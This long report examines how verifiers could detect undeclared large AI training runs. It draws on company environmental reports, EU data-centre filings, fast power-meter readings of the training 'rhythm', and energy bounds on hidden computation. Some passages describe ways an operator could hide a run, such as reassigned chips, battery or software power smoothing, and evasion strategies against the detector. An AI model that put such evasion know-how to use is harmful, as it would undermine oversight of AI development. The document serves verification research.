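Hyperscalers already publish annual environmental reports, while chip registries and routine inspections are still mostly proposals. Some of these reports now list electricity use by location. The example run accounts for around 1% or less of a company's yearly electricity use, but it can be a large share of one location's.

### What the four companies publish

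Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers calendar year 2025, and New Project Media gives its release date as June 30, 2026. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) came out in July 2026 but covers a fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) covers 2024, and the accompanying report came out in September 2025. Amazon released its report covering 2025 on July 1, 2026 (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*). The accounting firms Ernst & Young and Deloitte reviewed some of the figures.

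| Company | Period | Published | Electricity by location | Leased data centers | What accountants reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Calendar 2025 | June 30, 2026 | Not in the reviewed figures | In the company total | Company energy total |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2026 | 29 locations | Not in the figures by location | Company total, but not the locations |
| Meta | Calendar 2024 | September 12, 2025 | 18 sites | One combined line | Selected figures |
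| Amazon | Calendar 2025 | July 1, 2026 | None | No total published | Only a percentage |

The delay is longer than the publication dates suggest, because a run can end long before the reporting year does. If the example run had started on the first day of each company's reporting year, Google's figures would have appeared almost 15 months after the run ended, Meta's 17 months after and Microsoft's 21 months after. By then, the developer could have released the model and replaced it with a newer one.

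Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, show how much can change in that time. Microsoft's table omits Wisconsin and lists Atlanta at 11.7 GWh for the year, an average load of 1.3 MW. As of December 2026, the newest public figures for Microsoft's locations therefore don't show how much electricity its most important training sites use.

Leased data centers leave a larger gap, because Microsoft's table covers only data centers that the company owns and operates. The table also omits a few small locations and the power used to test new buildings. The 29 locations it lists used 15.9 TWh, or 43% of Microsoft's electricity. The remaining 21.1 TWh, an average load of 2.4 GW, is reported only by world region. The table gives locations for 56% of the electricity Microsoft used in North America, 36% of what it used in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and only 13% of what it used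 in Asia.

Meta's table is more complete. The 18 named sites used 14.9 TWh in 2024, 81% of the company's electricity. The table combines all large leased facilities into one line, and their total use grew from 0.8 TWh in 2020 to 3.1 TWh in 2024. It doubled in 2023 alone, though part of that jump may be due to accounting, because Meta started that year to count emissions from cooling and other overhead at leased data centers as its own operational emissions. In 2024 the total rose by another 0.88 TWh, enough for three example runs, but outsiders can't tell which leased facilities used the additional electricity.

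Google's reviewed figures break down emissions by region, but not energy. One of the two methods for calculating these emissions multiplies electricity use by the average emissions of the local grid. By that method, 77% of Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy were in North America. At the company's average of about 0.35 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the example run would have added 92,000 tons, or 0.8% of the North American figure. Emissions per megawatt-hour differ between grids by far more than 0.8%, so a reader could not work backward from the emissions to find the run.

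Amazon's figures are the least useful for this purpose. Ernst & Young reviewed the claim that renewable energy matched 100% of Amazon's electricity use, but the firm's letter gives only the percentage, not the total electricity use. That total would include warehouses, offices and grocery stores as well as leased data centers. Trellis notes that Amazon does not give separate emissions for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon's *2025 AWS Summary* reports that the company added more than 1.2 GW of data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025, eleven times the load of the example run.

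### Estimates in place of readings

Companies do not have a meter reading for every building. Where Microsoft lacks one, it estimates electricity use from the data center's capacity in megawatts. Amazon estimates a data center's use from actual data for similar operations, adjusted for differences in equipment efficiency.

These shortcuts are sensible for an annual total, but they remove the information a verifier needs. An estimate based on capacity gives the same electricity use for a building that is training a model and a half-empty building of the same capacity. An estimate based on similar buildings replaces an unusual load with an ordinary one. Microsoft's table does not mark which of the 29 figures are estimates, so a reader cannot exclude them.

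### What the accountants check

All of these reviews give "limited assurance". The accountants mainly ask questions and analyze whether the figures are plausible, then report that they know of no important correction the figures need. Deloitte also compared some of Microsoft's figures with underlying records, checked calculations or watched how staff collected data. Both firms say that a full examination would give much stronger assurance.

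Published figures can change even after an outside review. Microsoft recently found water use that it had not reported before and revised its figures for every earlier year, including those for 2020, which an outside firm had verified at the time. Deloitte's reviews do not cover such revisions. A verifier comparing years should therefore save old editions of the reports.

A stricter audit would make the totals more accurate but would not help much in finding an undeclared training run. The utility bill would include the run's electricity, and the company could report it correctly without disclosing the run, because the accountants check how much electricity the company used, not what its computers were doing. None of the electricity tables from Microsoft or Meta separates training from other work, and neither does the energy total reviewed for Alphabet.

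### Ruling out a run at one location

Even so, a reader can use a location's annual figure to rule out larger runs there. The example run uses 264 GWh, so it cannot have taken place at a location that used less than that in the year.

| Microsoft location | Electricity, fiscal 2025 | Average load | Example run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 GWh | 355 MW | 8% |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2,152 GWh | 246 MW | 12% |
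| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 GWh | 164 MW | 18% |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 GWh | 149 MW | 20% |
| Singapore | 339 GWh | 39 MW | 78% |
| Busan, South Korea | 197 GWh | 22 MW | 134% |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 12 GWh | 1.3 MW | 2,250% |

By this test, 16 of the 29 locations could not have hosted the whole run in data centers Microsoft owns. Singapore is also very unlikely to have hosted it, because all other work there would have had to run on an average of 9 MW.

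Excluding these 16 locations narrows the search only slightly. Together they used 4% of the electricity in the table, and nobody would have looked for a frontier run at most of them. The run would fit at any of the other 13. The table also excludes fewer locations if the run crosses from one fiscal year into the next. If half of the run fell in each year, it would need 132 GWh in each, and the table alone could no longer exclude Busan. A run on newer chips would need less energy, which would also make locations harder to exclude.

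Each location in Microsoft's table is a metropolitan area, which may contain several data centers. The table also covers only one year, so it does not show whether the 2,152 GWh used in Des Moines was a rise or a fall, and the figure cannot yet reveal anything unusual.

The company reports give a firmer result on fuel use, which helps to check whether a site made its own power. If it did, a limit based on its grid connection would not hold. In fiscal 2025, Microsoft burned diesel, oil and natural gas containing 327 GWh of energy. Generators turn roughly 40% of a fuel's energy into electricity, so all of this fuel could have produced about 131 GWh, half of what the example run needs. Meta's fuels in 2024 contained 218 GWh, which is less than the run's electricity even before any losses. If these figures are right, neither company could have powered the run with its own generators in the year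 it reported. The figures do not cover a separate company's power plant next to a data center, because the operator would buy that plant's output as electricity.

### Five years at New Albany

Meta's table goes back to 2020, so a reader can look for a training run in the year-to-year changes. New Albany, Ohio, shows why that is difficult.

| Year | Electricity | Average load | Change from previous year | Change in example runs |
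|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 270 GWh | 31 MW | | |
| 2021 | 511 GWh | 58 MW | +241 GWh | +0.9 |
| 2022 | 703 GWh | 80 MW | +191 GWh | +0.7 |
| 2023 | 793 GWh | 91 MW | +90 GWh | +0.3 |
| 2024 | 521 GWh | 59 MW | −272 GWh | −1.0 |

The rise in 2021 came from the site's growth. It is almost the size of the example run, but it cannot have been such a run because NVIDIA had not yet released the H100 and nobody was training models with anything like that much computation.

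The fall in 2024 is harder to explain, and Meta gives no reason for it. The company may have removed old servers to make room for new ones or moved work to other sites. The annual figure alone does not rule out a training run. If the example run had taken place there in 2024, it would have used half of the site's electricity, and all other use would have had to fall from 793 to 257 GWh, which is unlikely.

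Other columns in the index add little. New Albany's emissions from electricity fell by 40%, but Meta calculates them by multiplying electricity use by an emission factor for the grid, so they are not an independent measurement. Water use is separate evidence, but it rose by 19% while electricity use fell by a third. A data center's water use also depends on its cooling system and the weather, so this discrepancy may have nothing to do with computing.

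Weather can at least be ruled out as a cause of large changes in electricity use. At Meta's average PUE of 1.08, cooling and other overhead would have taken about 7% of New Albany's electricity in 2023, or 59 GWh. Even a year without cooling would have changed the site's total by less than the example run.

### Would the run stand out from growth?

New Albany is only one site, and its electricity use is fairly erratic, but large rises are ordinary across Meta's named sites. The table allows 59 year-to-year comparisons. Electricity use rose by more than the example run's 264 GWh in 12 of them and fell by more than that in one.

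But a reader would expect sites to grow, and might forecast that each site's electricity use would rise by as many gigawatt-hours as it had the year before. Testing this forecast requires three years of figures, which leaves 43 cases. The forecast was wrong by more than 264 GWh in only two. It was 309 GWh too low at Prineville, Oregon, in 2023 and 362 GWh too high at New Albany in 2024.

This is much more accurate than the same kind of forecast for company totals, which for Google was off by the energy of 14 training runs. If a Meta site had used an unexpected 264 GWh on top of its usual growth, a careful reader would probably have noticed. But the data predate the largest AI construction projects, and sites that grow by hundreds of megawatts a year will be harder to predict.

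The reader would have noticed the new chips, not the training. An owner who buys 100,000 accelerators keeps using them after 100 days. If the accelerators served users at 88 MW all year, they would use 771 GWh. If they did the example run for 100 days and served users for the other 265, they would use 824 GWh. Both totals are far above the 264 GWh used by the run itself, and they differ by only 53 GWh, or 7%.

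The run adds only that same 53 GWh when it takes over chips that were already serving users. The simple forecast missed by more than this in nearly two thirds of the 43 cases, so a run on reassigned chips would usually be indistinguishable from normal variation in a site's annual figure.

Small, steady sites are exceptions. Meta's data center in Odense, Denmark, used 518 GWh in both 2022 and 2023, then 569 GWh in 2024. The 51 GWh rise is almost exactly what reassigning 100,000 accelerators would cause, but the site was too small for the example run, because those accelerators would have used 771 GWh a year for serving alone. A verifier should therefore always check both the change in a site's electricity use and its total use.

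Meta's reports are also the easiest of the four companies' to interpret this way, because Meta runs its data centers mostly for its own products, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon also rent computing to outside customers. At a cloud site, an unexpected 264 GWh could come from a customer who moved in that year. The annual figure would look the same even if that customer were an AI developer openly training a model.

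### What governments collect

Companies choose what to put in their environmental reports, but the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers to report if their installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. That is about 1/200 of the power demand of the servers in the example run. The rule also covers leased space, because it applies to the data center regardless of who owns the servers. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

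Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364, which the European Commission adopted in March 2024, required operators to send their first figures to a European database by September 15, 2024. They must send new figures by May 15 each year for the previous calendar year. The electricity used by a run that ended in April would therefore enter the database about 13 months later, only slightly sooner than it would appear in Google's public report.

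The database covers more than any of the companies publish. For each data center, the operator reports total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, and the power demand of the installed equipment. It also reports figures for water, waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic in and out.

With the first few of these, an official could calculate how heavily the equipment was used. If a 300 MW campus moved 100,000 accelerators from serving to training for 100 days, its computing equipment would use 48 GWh (2%) more energy, while its installed power stayed the same. The official could then distinguish heavier use of existing machines from the addition of new ones, which the company reports do not allow. The official still could not tell whether the increase came from training or from heavier use of the company's chatbot.

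No indicator records what the servers computed. Data traffic comes closest, because training at a single site requires little data exchange with the outside world during the run. But a campus serving a language model can also use a great deal of electricity for very little traffic, because a few paragraphs of text take up less space than one photograph. At an ordinary cloud site, video and file storage make up much of the traffic and would hide the difference.

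The public sees none of this for individual data centers. As adopted, the regulation lets the Commission publish only national and EU-wide totals and averages, and requires the Commission and member states to keep each data center's figures confidential. The directive separately requires operators to make information public, except for trade secrets.

One run is a small part of an EU-wide or national total, so these totals have the same weakness as a company total. Microsoft's voluntary report is therefore more informative to an outsider than the EU scheme's public data for the three largest European locations in the report's table: Dublin, Hollands Kroon in the Netherlands, and Gävle–Sandviken in Sweden.

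In the United States, a federal survey of electricity companies, Form EIA-861, collects each utility's sales by broad class of customer, such as residential, commercial and industrial. A data center's electricity is normally counted with that of offices, shops or factories in the same class. If a small utility supplies a very large campus, the campus may dominate its class, and a new load could be visible. For a large utility with many data centers, the survey cannot even show which campus grew.

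### What finer figures would add

The simplest improvement would be to publish the same figures monthly. Meta's Prineville site used 1,728 GWh in 2024, an average of 144 GWh a month. If the example run used additional chips, it would raise the annual figure by 15% but the figure for a full month of training by 56%. If it used reassigned chips, the increases would be 3% and 11%.

Monthly figures would also show roughly when a change began and ended. Prineville's average load grew by about 40 MW between 2023 and 2024, or a little over 3 MW a month. A rise of 22 MW from one month to the next would equal more than six months of growth. A fall of the same size three months later would be even more unusual, because new servers could explain only the rise.

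Collecting such figures would take little extra work. Ernst & Young lists monthly utility bills and meter readings among the data that Alphabet already uses, and Amazon starts from metered figures and utility invoices. Listing leased data centers by location, marking which figures are estimates, and giving each location's installed capacity next to its electricity use would help almost as much.

Companies can already break down their figures in much more detail than they publish. Amazon offers cloud customers a tool that estimates the emissions from their use of AWS by region, service and account. A developer that rents its chips from Amazon could show these estimates to a verifier. They would cover everything the account did, so they would not identify a training run, but they would link part of a site's load to one customer.

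Operators have commercial reasons not to disclose a site's electricity use. Someone who knows that figure and the type of chip installed can estimate how many chips are there, and so how fast the company is expanding. Alphabet already guards against this kind of inference by combining the emissions from making its servers and buildings with those from products it has sold, citing business confidentiality. Microsoft and Amazon report emissions from making their servers and buildings separately. These rose by 44% and 43% respectively in their latest reporting years, which gives competitors a fair idea of how quickly each company is building.

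The objection is strongest for a campus with a single large customer. Competitors might be able to infer from the site's monthly figures when that customer started and finished its largest training runs. A verifier would want the same information, so obscuring it to protect the company would also make the figures less useful for verification.

Security is a less convincing reason to withhold annual figures. Large data centers are visible from the air, and Microsoft and Meta already name most of the places where they own them, so a yearly total would give an attacker little extra help. Readings every few minutes or seconds are a more serious concern because they show in detail when a site draws power, which could help someone attack it or the local grid. A company could give those readings to a regulator without publishing them.

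## Recognizing training by its rhythm at the power meter

A regulator that received several power readings a second could look for the iteration cadence, the regular rise and fall in power as accelerators train in step. Because this rhythm is evidence of what the chips are doing, it could reveal a run even if the chips had previously been serving users and the campus's average load barely changed when they switched to training.

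### Why the chips swing together

The accelerators' power use rises and falls together because none of them can start the next training step until all have exchanged their results. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this cycle as lasting about a second, with computing taking up 55–80% of it and power dropping by about 30% during the exchange. The example run's servers draw about 100 MW, so their power would swing by about 30 MW.

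When servers answer users' requests instead, their variations are mostly out of step and partly cancel out. For N servers:

synchronized swing = N × swing of one server

independent variation = √N × variation of one server

The table applies these formulas to servers with eight H100s each, assuming that each server draws 8 kW and that its draw varies by 30%, or 2.4 kW. The last row has as many servers as the example run.

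| Servers | Swing if synchronized | Typical variation if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 kW | 2.4 kW |
| 100 | 240 kW | 24 kW |
| 12,500 | 30 MW | 0.27 MW |

The real contrast is probably smaller, because the largest models run on groups of servers whose power varies together. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, expect serving to rely increasingly on such groups. If the 12,500 servers worked in groups of eight, their combined variation would be about 0.76 MW, still only a fortieth of the swing in training.

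### Evidence from real data centers

Data center operators see these swings in practice. Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of H100 GPUs during a large training job and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. They report that the swings are visible in racks and rows of racks, and potentially in the supply to a whole data center, where they can reach tens of megawatts.

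Meta reported similar swings from training Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 H100s, which had about 30 MW of computing capacity. It gave several causes, including exchanges between GPUs, pauses to save the model, and the start or end of a job. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also cite a Google Cloud chart in which the load fluctuates by 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud data center and by 15 MW at an AI data center.

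Grid engineers study the rhythm because it can damage equipment or spread across the grid. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a faulty power plant in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation in 2019, with one cycle every four seconds. The oscillation reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. A verifier who detects a rhythm somewhere on the grid therefore cannot assume it comes from the nearest data center, and should measure the power flowing into the campus itself.

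Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a report for the US Department of Energy, confirm that AI training differs from the work of ordinary data centers, where the power fluctuations of many independent tasks tend to average out. They report that power use during AI training oscillates at 0.1 to 1 cycle a second, somewhat slower than in Ko and Zhu's model.

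### How the detector follows a changing rhythm

The rhythm can change during a run because every training step waits for the slowest accelerator. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. A verifier therefore can't rely on finding a strong variation at one frequency. Kimpson and colleagues addressed this by adapting a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

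Their detector takes five minutes of power readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it computes a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, a range that it divides into 23 narrow bins. It then compares each bin with the median of all the bins in the same frame:

contrast = ln(strength of the bin ÷ median strength)

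A bin of median strength has a contrast of 0, and one 20 times as strong has a contrast of 3. The comparison is within a single frame, so a general rise in the data center's load does not look like a rhythm.

The detector next looks for a path through the frames, with one bin in each, that stays on strong bins without jumping around:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

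If a rhythm has a contrast of 3 and moves by one bin between frames, it still adds 2 to the sum each time. In random noise, the strongest bin is in a different place in every frame, so the penalty for jumping cancels much of the gain. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without checking them all.

Finally, the detector compares the best score with a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues chose the threshold so that only 1% of traces without a large training run would exceed it. In one illustration, the threshold was about 0.91 and a trace of a data center serving users scored 0.73.

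### Detection rates in simulated data centers

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector only on simulated power traces, because operators keep measurements of whole data centers private. They generated 200 traces dominated by one training run and 200 dominated by serving, and added eight small training and fine-tuning jobs to every trace. The detector found every run with a steady or moderately changing rhythm, and 96% of those whose rhythm changed the most. A simpler test for a single fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with a moderately changing one.

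A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high if the verifier acts on every five-minute window. There are 288 windows in a day, so a data center without a large run would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues also developed a test that combines the windows. It ranks each window's score among 5,000 scores from traces without a large run, converts the rank into a number, and multiplies the numbers as the day goes on. High scores raise the product and ordinary ones lower it. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. Two windows at the start that both outscored all 5,000 would be enough to trigger it. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, this test gave three false alarms.

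The strongest strategy for hiding the rhythm went undetected through a full day of observation in 13% of runs, but in a small-scale experiment it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

How well these rates apply to real data centers depends on how realistic the simulation is. The training part has some support, since Ko and Zhu took its main numbers from published measurements and report that its output resembles public power traces. Kimpson and colleagues devised the serving part themselves and have not checked it against measurements. They deliberately made the power used for serving vary strongly and modeled serving as one large system, so its variations do not cancel out. In that respect, a real campus should be easier to judge than the simulated one.

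Detection could also be harder for reinforcement learning, which the simulations do not include. In this kind of training, a model learns partly from answers it has generated itself. Generating the answers is inference, so the rhythm might be weaker. Better data will be hard to find. A participant in a webinar by Chatterjee (2026), *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, noted that very few recordings from actual data centers are public. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

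### Which meters are fast enough

A meter must take more than two readings per cycle to show a rhythm reliably. The fastest rhythm in the search range has 1.7 cycles a second, so it requires about 3.4 readings a second. Two readings a second were enough in the simulations, but only because the simulated meter did not filter out faster variations. Those variations appeared at a false, lower frequency, where the detector still found them. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

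Each reading must also cover a short enough time. Detection stayed at 94% when each reading averaged power over half a second, but fell to 32% with one-second averages, because a full second can contain a whole cycle and hide its rise and fall.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe several kinds of instrument that grid companies already use. The table compares them with an ordinary smart meter.

| Instrument | Readings | Training rhythms it can show |
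|---|---|---|
| Smart meter for billing | Every 15–60 minutes | None |
| Grid control system (SCADA) | Every 1–5 seconds | At best, cycles longer than 2–10 seconds |
| Phasor measurement unit (PMU) | 30–120 a second | The whole search range |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands a second | The whole search range, if it records continuously |

A PMU estimates the strength and timing of the grid's alternating current. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, notes that PMUs detect slow oscillations very well but can miss or distort fast ones. This matters little here because the international standard requires even the less selective type of PMU to measure variations of up to 2 cycles a second accurately. Waveform recorders preserve more detail, but many save data only when a disturbance triggers them.

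The detector's search range may be a bigger problem than the instruments. It covers cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while Chatterjee and colleagues give 1 to 10 seconds as typical. Choukse and colleagues report that the largest jobs can take tens of seconds per cycle. Epoch AI's assumptions about batch size imply 16-second steps for the example run, which would make its main rhythm too slow for the detector as tested.

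The verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles of the slowest rhythm in the current range, so capturing five cycles of a 16-second rhythm would take an 80-second frame. The readings could then be less frequent, so a SCADA system might be fast enough. But slow changes in other equipment, such as cooling, could interfere more with these slower rhythms, which Kimpson and colleagues did not test.

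More sites may soon have suitable instruments. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about large computing sites titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. NERC asks transmission companies to install devices that record continuously at lower resolution and switch to higher resolution during disturbances. It also asks grid planners to find out what each site is for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and to review sites whose use changes greatly. A strong training rhythm at a site declared as inference only would be a reason to ask questions.

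The alert is not binding, but NERC is also preparing mandatory standards. NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) includes a draft on disturbance monitoring at such sites. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW on high-voltage connections. NERC submitted a proposal to the federal energy regulator in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

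### A run on a campus with other work

In Kimpson and colleagues' main test, the training run accounted for 90% of the peak power of all AI work behind the meter. The example run's share would be much lower, at about 37% of the load on one 300 MW campus, or 7% of the load on each campus if the run were split across five.

The detector also found every run in tests where the run made up 20% to 90% of the load. But the rest of the load in those tests was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, so the results do not show how well the detector works when most of a campus is serving users. In a separate test closer to that situation, three other detection methods, which use several features of the power trace, caught every run that made up half the load alongside unrelated work. Nobody has published a test of a run that makes up 7% of the load.

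A rough calculation suggests that a share of 7% might still be enough. One fifth of the example run would swing by about 6 MW. If the other 278 MW of the campus went to servers like those in the first table, their independent variations would add up to about 0.4 MW, or 1.2 MW if they worked in groups of eight. The run's swing would be several times larger and concentrated in a narrow range of frequencies.

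This calculation assumes that nothing else on the campus has a strong rhythm. A second training job with 20,000 accelerators would make power use swing as much as the first does, and because the detector reports only the best path, it might follow the wrong job.

### Meters on buildings and rows

The verifier can increase the run's share of the measured load by moving the meter closer to the accelerators. Choukse and colleagues note that the machines in a large training job are usually close together and make up most of a data center. The table uses the sizes of the buildings and main switchboards at Meta's 150 MW site.

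| What the meter covers | Total load | Load of the run | Run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campus with the whole example run | 300 MW | 110 MW | 37% |
| A campus with one fifth of it | 300 MW | 22 MW | 7% |
| A building with that fifth | 30 MW | 22 MW | 73% |
| Rows used only for the run | 3 MW | 3 MW | 100% |

A meter on the building brings the share back into the range that Kimpson and colleagues tested. It helps less if the operator spreads the accelerators over many buildings, or if the building is very large. In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described a single Texas building, used by OpenAI, with about 300 MW of computing capacity. In a building that size, the verifier would need meters on switchboards or rows to get the same benefit.

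More meters also mean more false alarms. A 300 MW campus would have about 100 switchboards of 3 MW. If each meter had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one on the campus would be nearly 10%. The verifier could compensate by raising the alarm threshold for each meter, but detection would then take somewhat longer.

Kimpson and colleagues propose that the verifier own the meters and seal them against tampering. A meter that clamps around a supply cable could be added to an existing building. Sensors on the chips can also distinguish training from serving, but they require much closer access to the operator's hardware.

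### Other loads with a rhythm

The detector responds to a regular change in power, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several loads other than model training, including a repeating scientific calculation, a power controller that switched up and down, and user requests that arrived in regular waves. The three methods that use several features of the trace classified at least 97% of these as training. Faster readings would not help if the other load rose and fell exactly as training does.

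Ordinary AI services may cause false alarms too. Some operators process prompts on separate servers, which can settle into a regular cycle when demand is high. Batch inference can also produce a regular cycle, because the accelerators repeatedly process a large set of requests and then move data. A campus that only ran its own models on stored documents could therefore look as if it was training one.

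Cryptocurrency mining has also caused oscillations on a real grid. In October 2024, a PMU at a mining site in Texas showed the load varying by 25 MW about 7.5 times a second. A waveform recorder there showed that the load was actually varying by 50 MW about 23 times a second. The PMU took too few readings to show the real frequency, and its filters hid half of the swing. Both frequencies are well above the search range for training, but an even faster oscillation could appear inside that range on a PMU with the same reporting rate.

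Some false alarms are predictable. For example, the power controller of an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, produces its own rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second when its load varies. On a large campus, these rhythms should partly cancel out because nothing keeps the controllers in step. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. The verifier would need access to the site's hardware to make the list.

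A verifier should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask what was running, not as proof of a violation. The operator could answer with job records for the period, and the verifier could check whether the rhythm started and stopped when the recorded jobs did.

### Smaller training jobs that are allowed

A rule that restricts only the largest training runs still allows smaller ones, which also have a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues therefore set their threshold using traces that had no large run but still contained four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together accounted for 10% of the peak power. Leaving these jobs out when setting the threshold changed the detection rate by at most two percentage points.

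Some permitted jobs would be much larger than that. A run with 25,000 H100s, a quarter of the example run's accelerators, would do about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, just below the threshold in California's SB 53. It would draw about 27.5 MW, with swings of 7 or 8 MW. If a campus had declared such a run, the verifier would learn nothing new from an alarm, and an undeclared run could be going on at the same time.

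To tell the two cases apart, the verifier needs to know how large the run is. The rhythm at a single meter does not show this, and total energy use sets only a loose limit on the amount of computation. Meters on individual rows might help. All the accelerators in a synchronized run slow down when one does, so the rhythm in their rows should change in the same way at the same time. The verifier could add up the power drawn by the matching rows. If the total were 110 MW, those rows could not all belong to a declared run of 27.5 MW.

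The same comparison could link several campuses that exchange gradients at every step. It would not work between groups of accelerators that train at their own pace, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, because their rhythms would drift apart. Kimpson and colleagues did not test comparisons between meters.

### Power smoothing for the sake of the grid

Operators also have good reason to reduce the rhythm before it reaches the grid, because grid companies have proposed limits on power swings from large loads. Chatterjee and colleagues list several. The American Transmission Company would allow repeated changes of up to 25 MW within five seconds, and ERCOT in Texas up to 10 MW. If the example run's power swung by 30 MW once a second on a single campus, it would break both limits. Alberta's grid operator proposes only 16 kW per tenth of a second, which would allow a change of at most 80 kW in half a second,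 or about 0.3% of the run's swing.

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet such limits. Software can give accelerators extra calculations while they wait for each other. NVIDIA's GB200 has a built-in setting that keeps each chip's power above a chosen minimum. Batteries or other storage can charge while the accelerators exchange results and discharge while they compute. The researchers recommend combining storage in the racks with one of the other two methods.

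The first two methods use extra electricity. In a simulation based on a real training job, setting the minimum power draw at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. If the example run's whole load rose by the same percentage, it would draw almost 12 MW more. On the campus that moved 100,000 chips from serving to training, average load would then rise by about 34 MW instead of 22 MW. Although this smoothing makes the training rhythm harder to detect, it makes the rise in average load easier to see.

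Moderate smoothing should leave enough of the rhythm to detect. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated electrical equipment that removed half of the swing near the training frequency, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points. When the equipment removed at least 90% of the swing at the least favorable frequencies, the detector still found 45–63% of runs. Meeting ERCOT's proposed limit would require removing about two thirds of the example run's swing, which is between the two simulated cases. Meeting Alberta's limit would leave almost none of the swing at the grid connection.

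Storage that removes the power swing entirely would hide the rhythm from a meter on the grid side, but a meter between the storage and the accelerators could still detect it. xAI installed large Tesla batteries at its first Memphis data center to handle the fluctuations. If the batteries supply a whole site or building, the verifier can put a second meter on the building side. A meter on the batteries themselves would also work, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Storage inside the racks is harder to deal with, because even a meter on a row of racks would record only the smoothed load. The verifier would need a meter inside each rack.

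## How tightly measured energy limits hidden computation

A verifier can use a training rhythm to learn what kind of work the accelerators are doing, but legal thresholds are set in numbers of operations. Every operation uses energy, so a chip's energy use should limit how many operations it could have done. Baker and colleagues outlined a method based on this idea, which estimates a chip's rate of computation by multiplying its measured power by the number of operations it does per joule. They warned that working out this rate isn't simple, because a chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%.

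The three researchers who developed the rhythm detector later calculated how tight such a limit could be. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* defines β (beta) as the largest amount of hidden computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, expressed as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period at top speed. If β is 0.1, the operator could have done hidden work equal to a tenth of the chip's capacity without the total energy looking too high.

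### What one operation costs

The calculation starts from a simple model:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws even when it is not computing. Energy per operation is measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. The example run uses 264 GWh for 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 2.8 pJ per operation, including all overhead.

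Measured energy is harder to convert into a limit on hidden computation because some operations use far more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ.

| What varies | Most expensive compared with cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times |
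| The numbers in the matrices | 1.9 times |
| Where the chip fetches the numbers from | 1.04 times |
| Voltage, which rises with clock speed | about 1.5 times (estimated) |

The voltage figure is an estimate from chip physics because the researchers did not have permission to set the clock speed on the cluster they used.

The numbers being multiplied affect a chip's power use because transistors use energy when they switch, and varied data makes them switch more often than repetitive data does. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that an A100's power could differ by 67% between two multiplications of the same size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the calculation that drew more power was also about 4% slower. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient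 Era* (2026) reports differences of up to 100 watts on the newer H100 and H200, which have a limit of 700 watts.

Memory made little difference in these tests because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it, but other work reuses numbers less. According to *TokenJoule* (2026), an A100 needs about 105 pJ to fetch one byte from its main memory, as much energy as 150 operations on 16-bit numbers. Fetching the model's parameters could therefore use far more energy than the arithmetic when a chip generates text for only a few users at a time.

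### Two limits on hidden work

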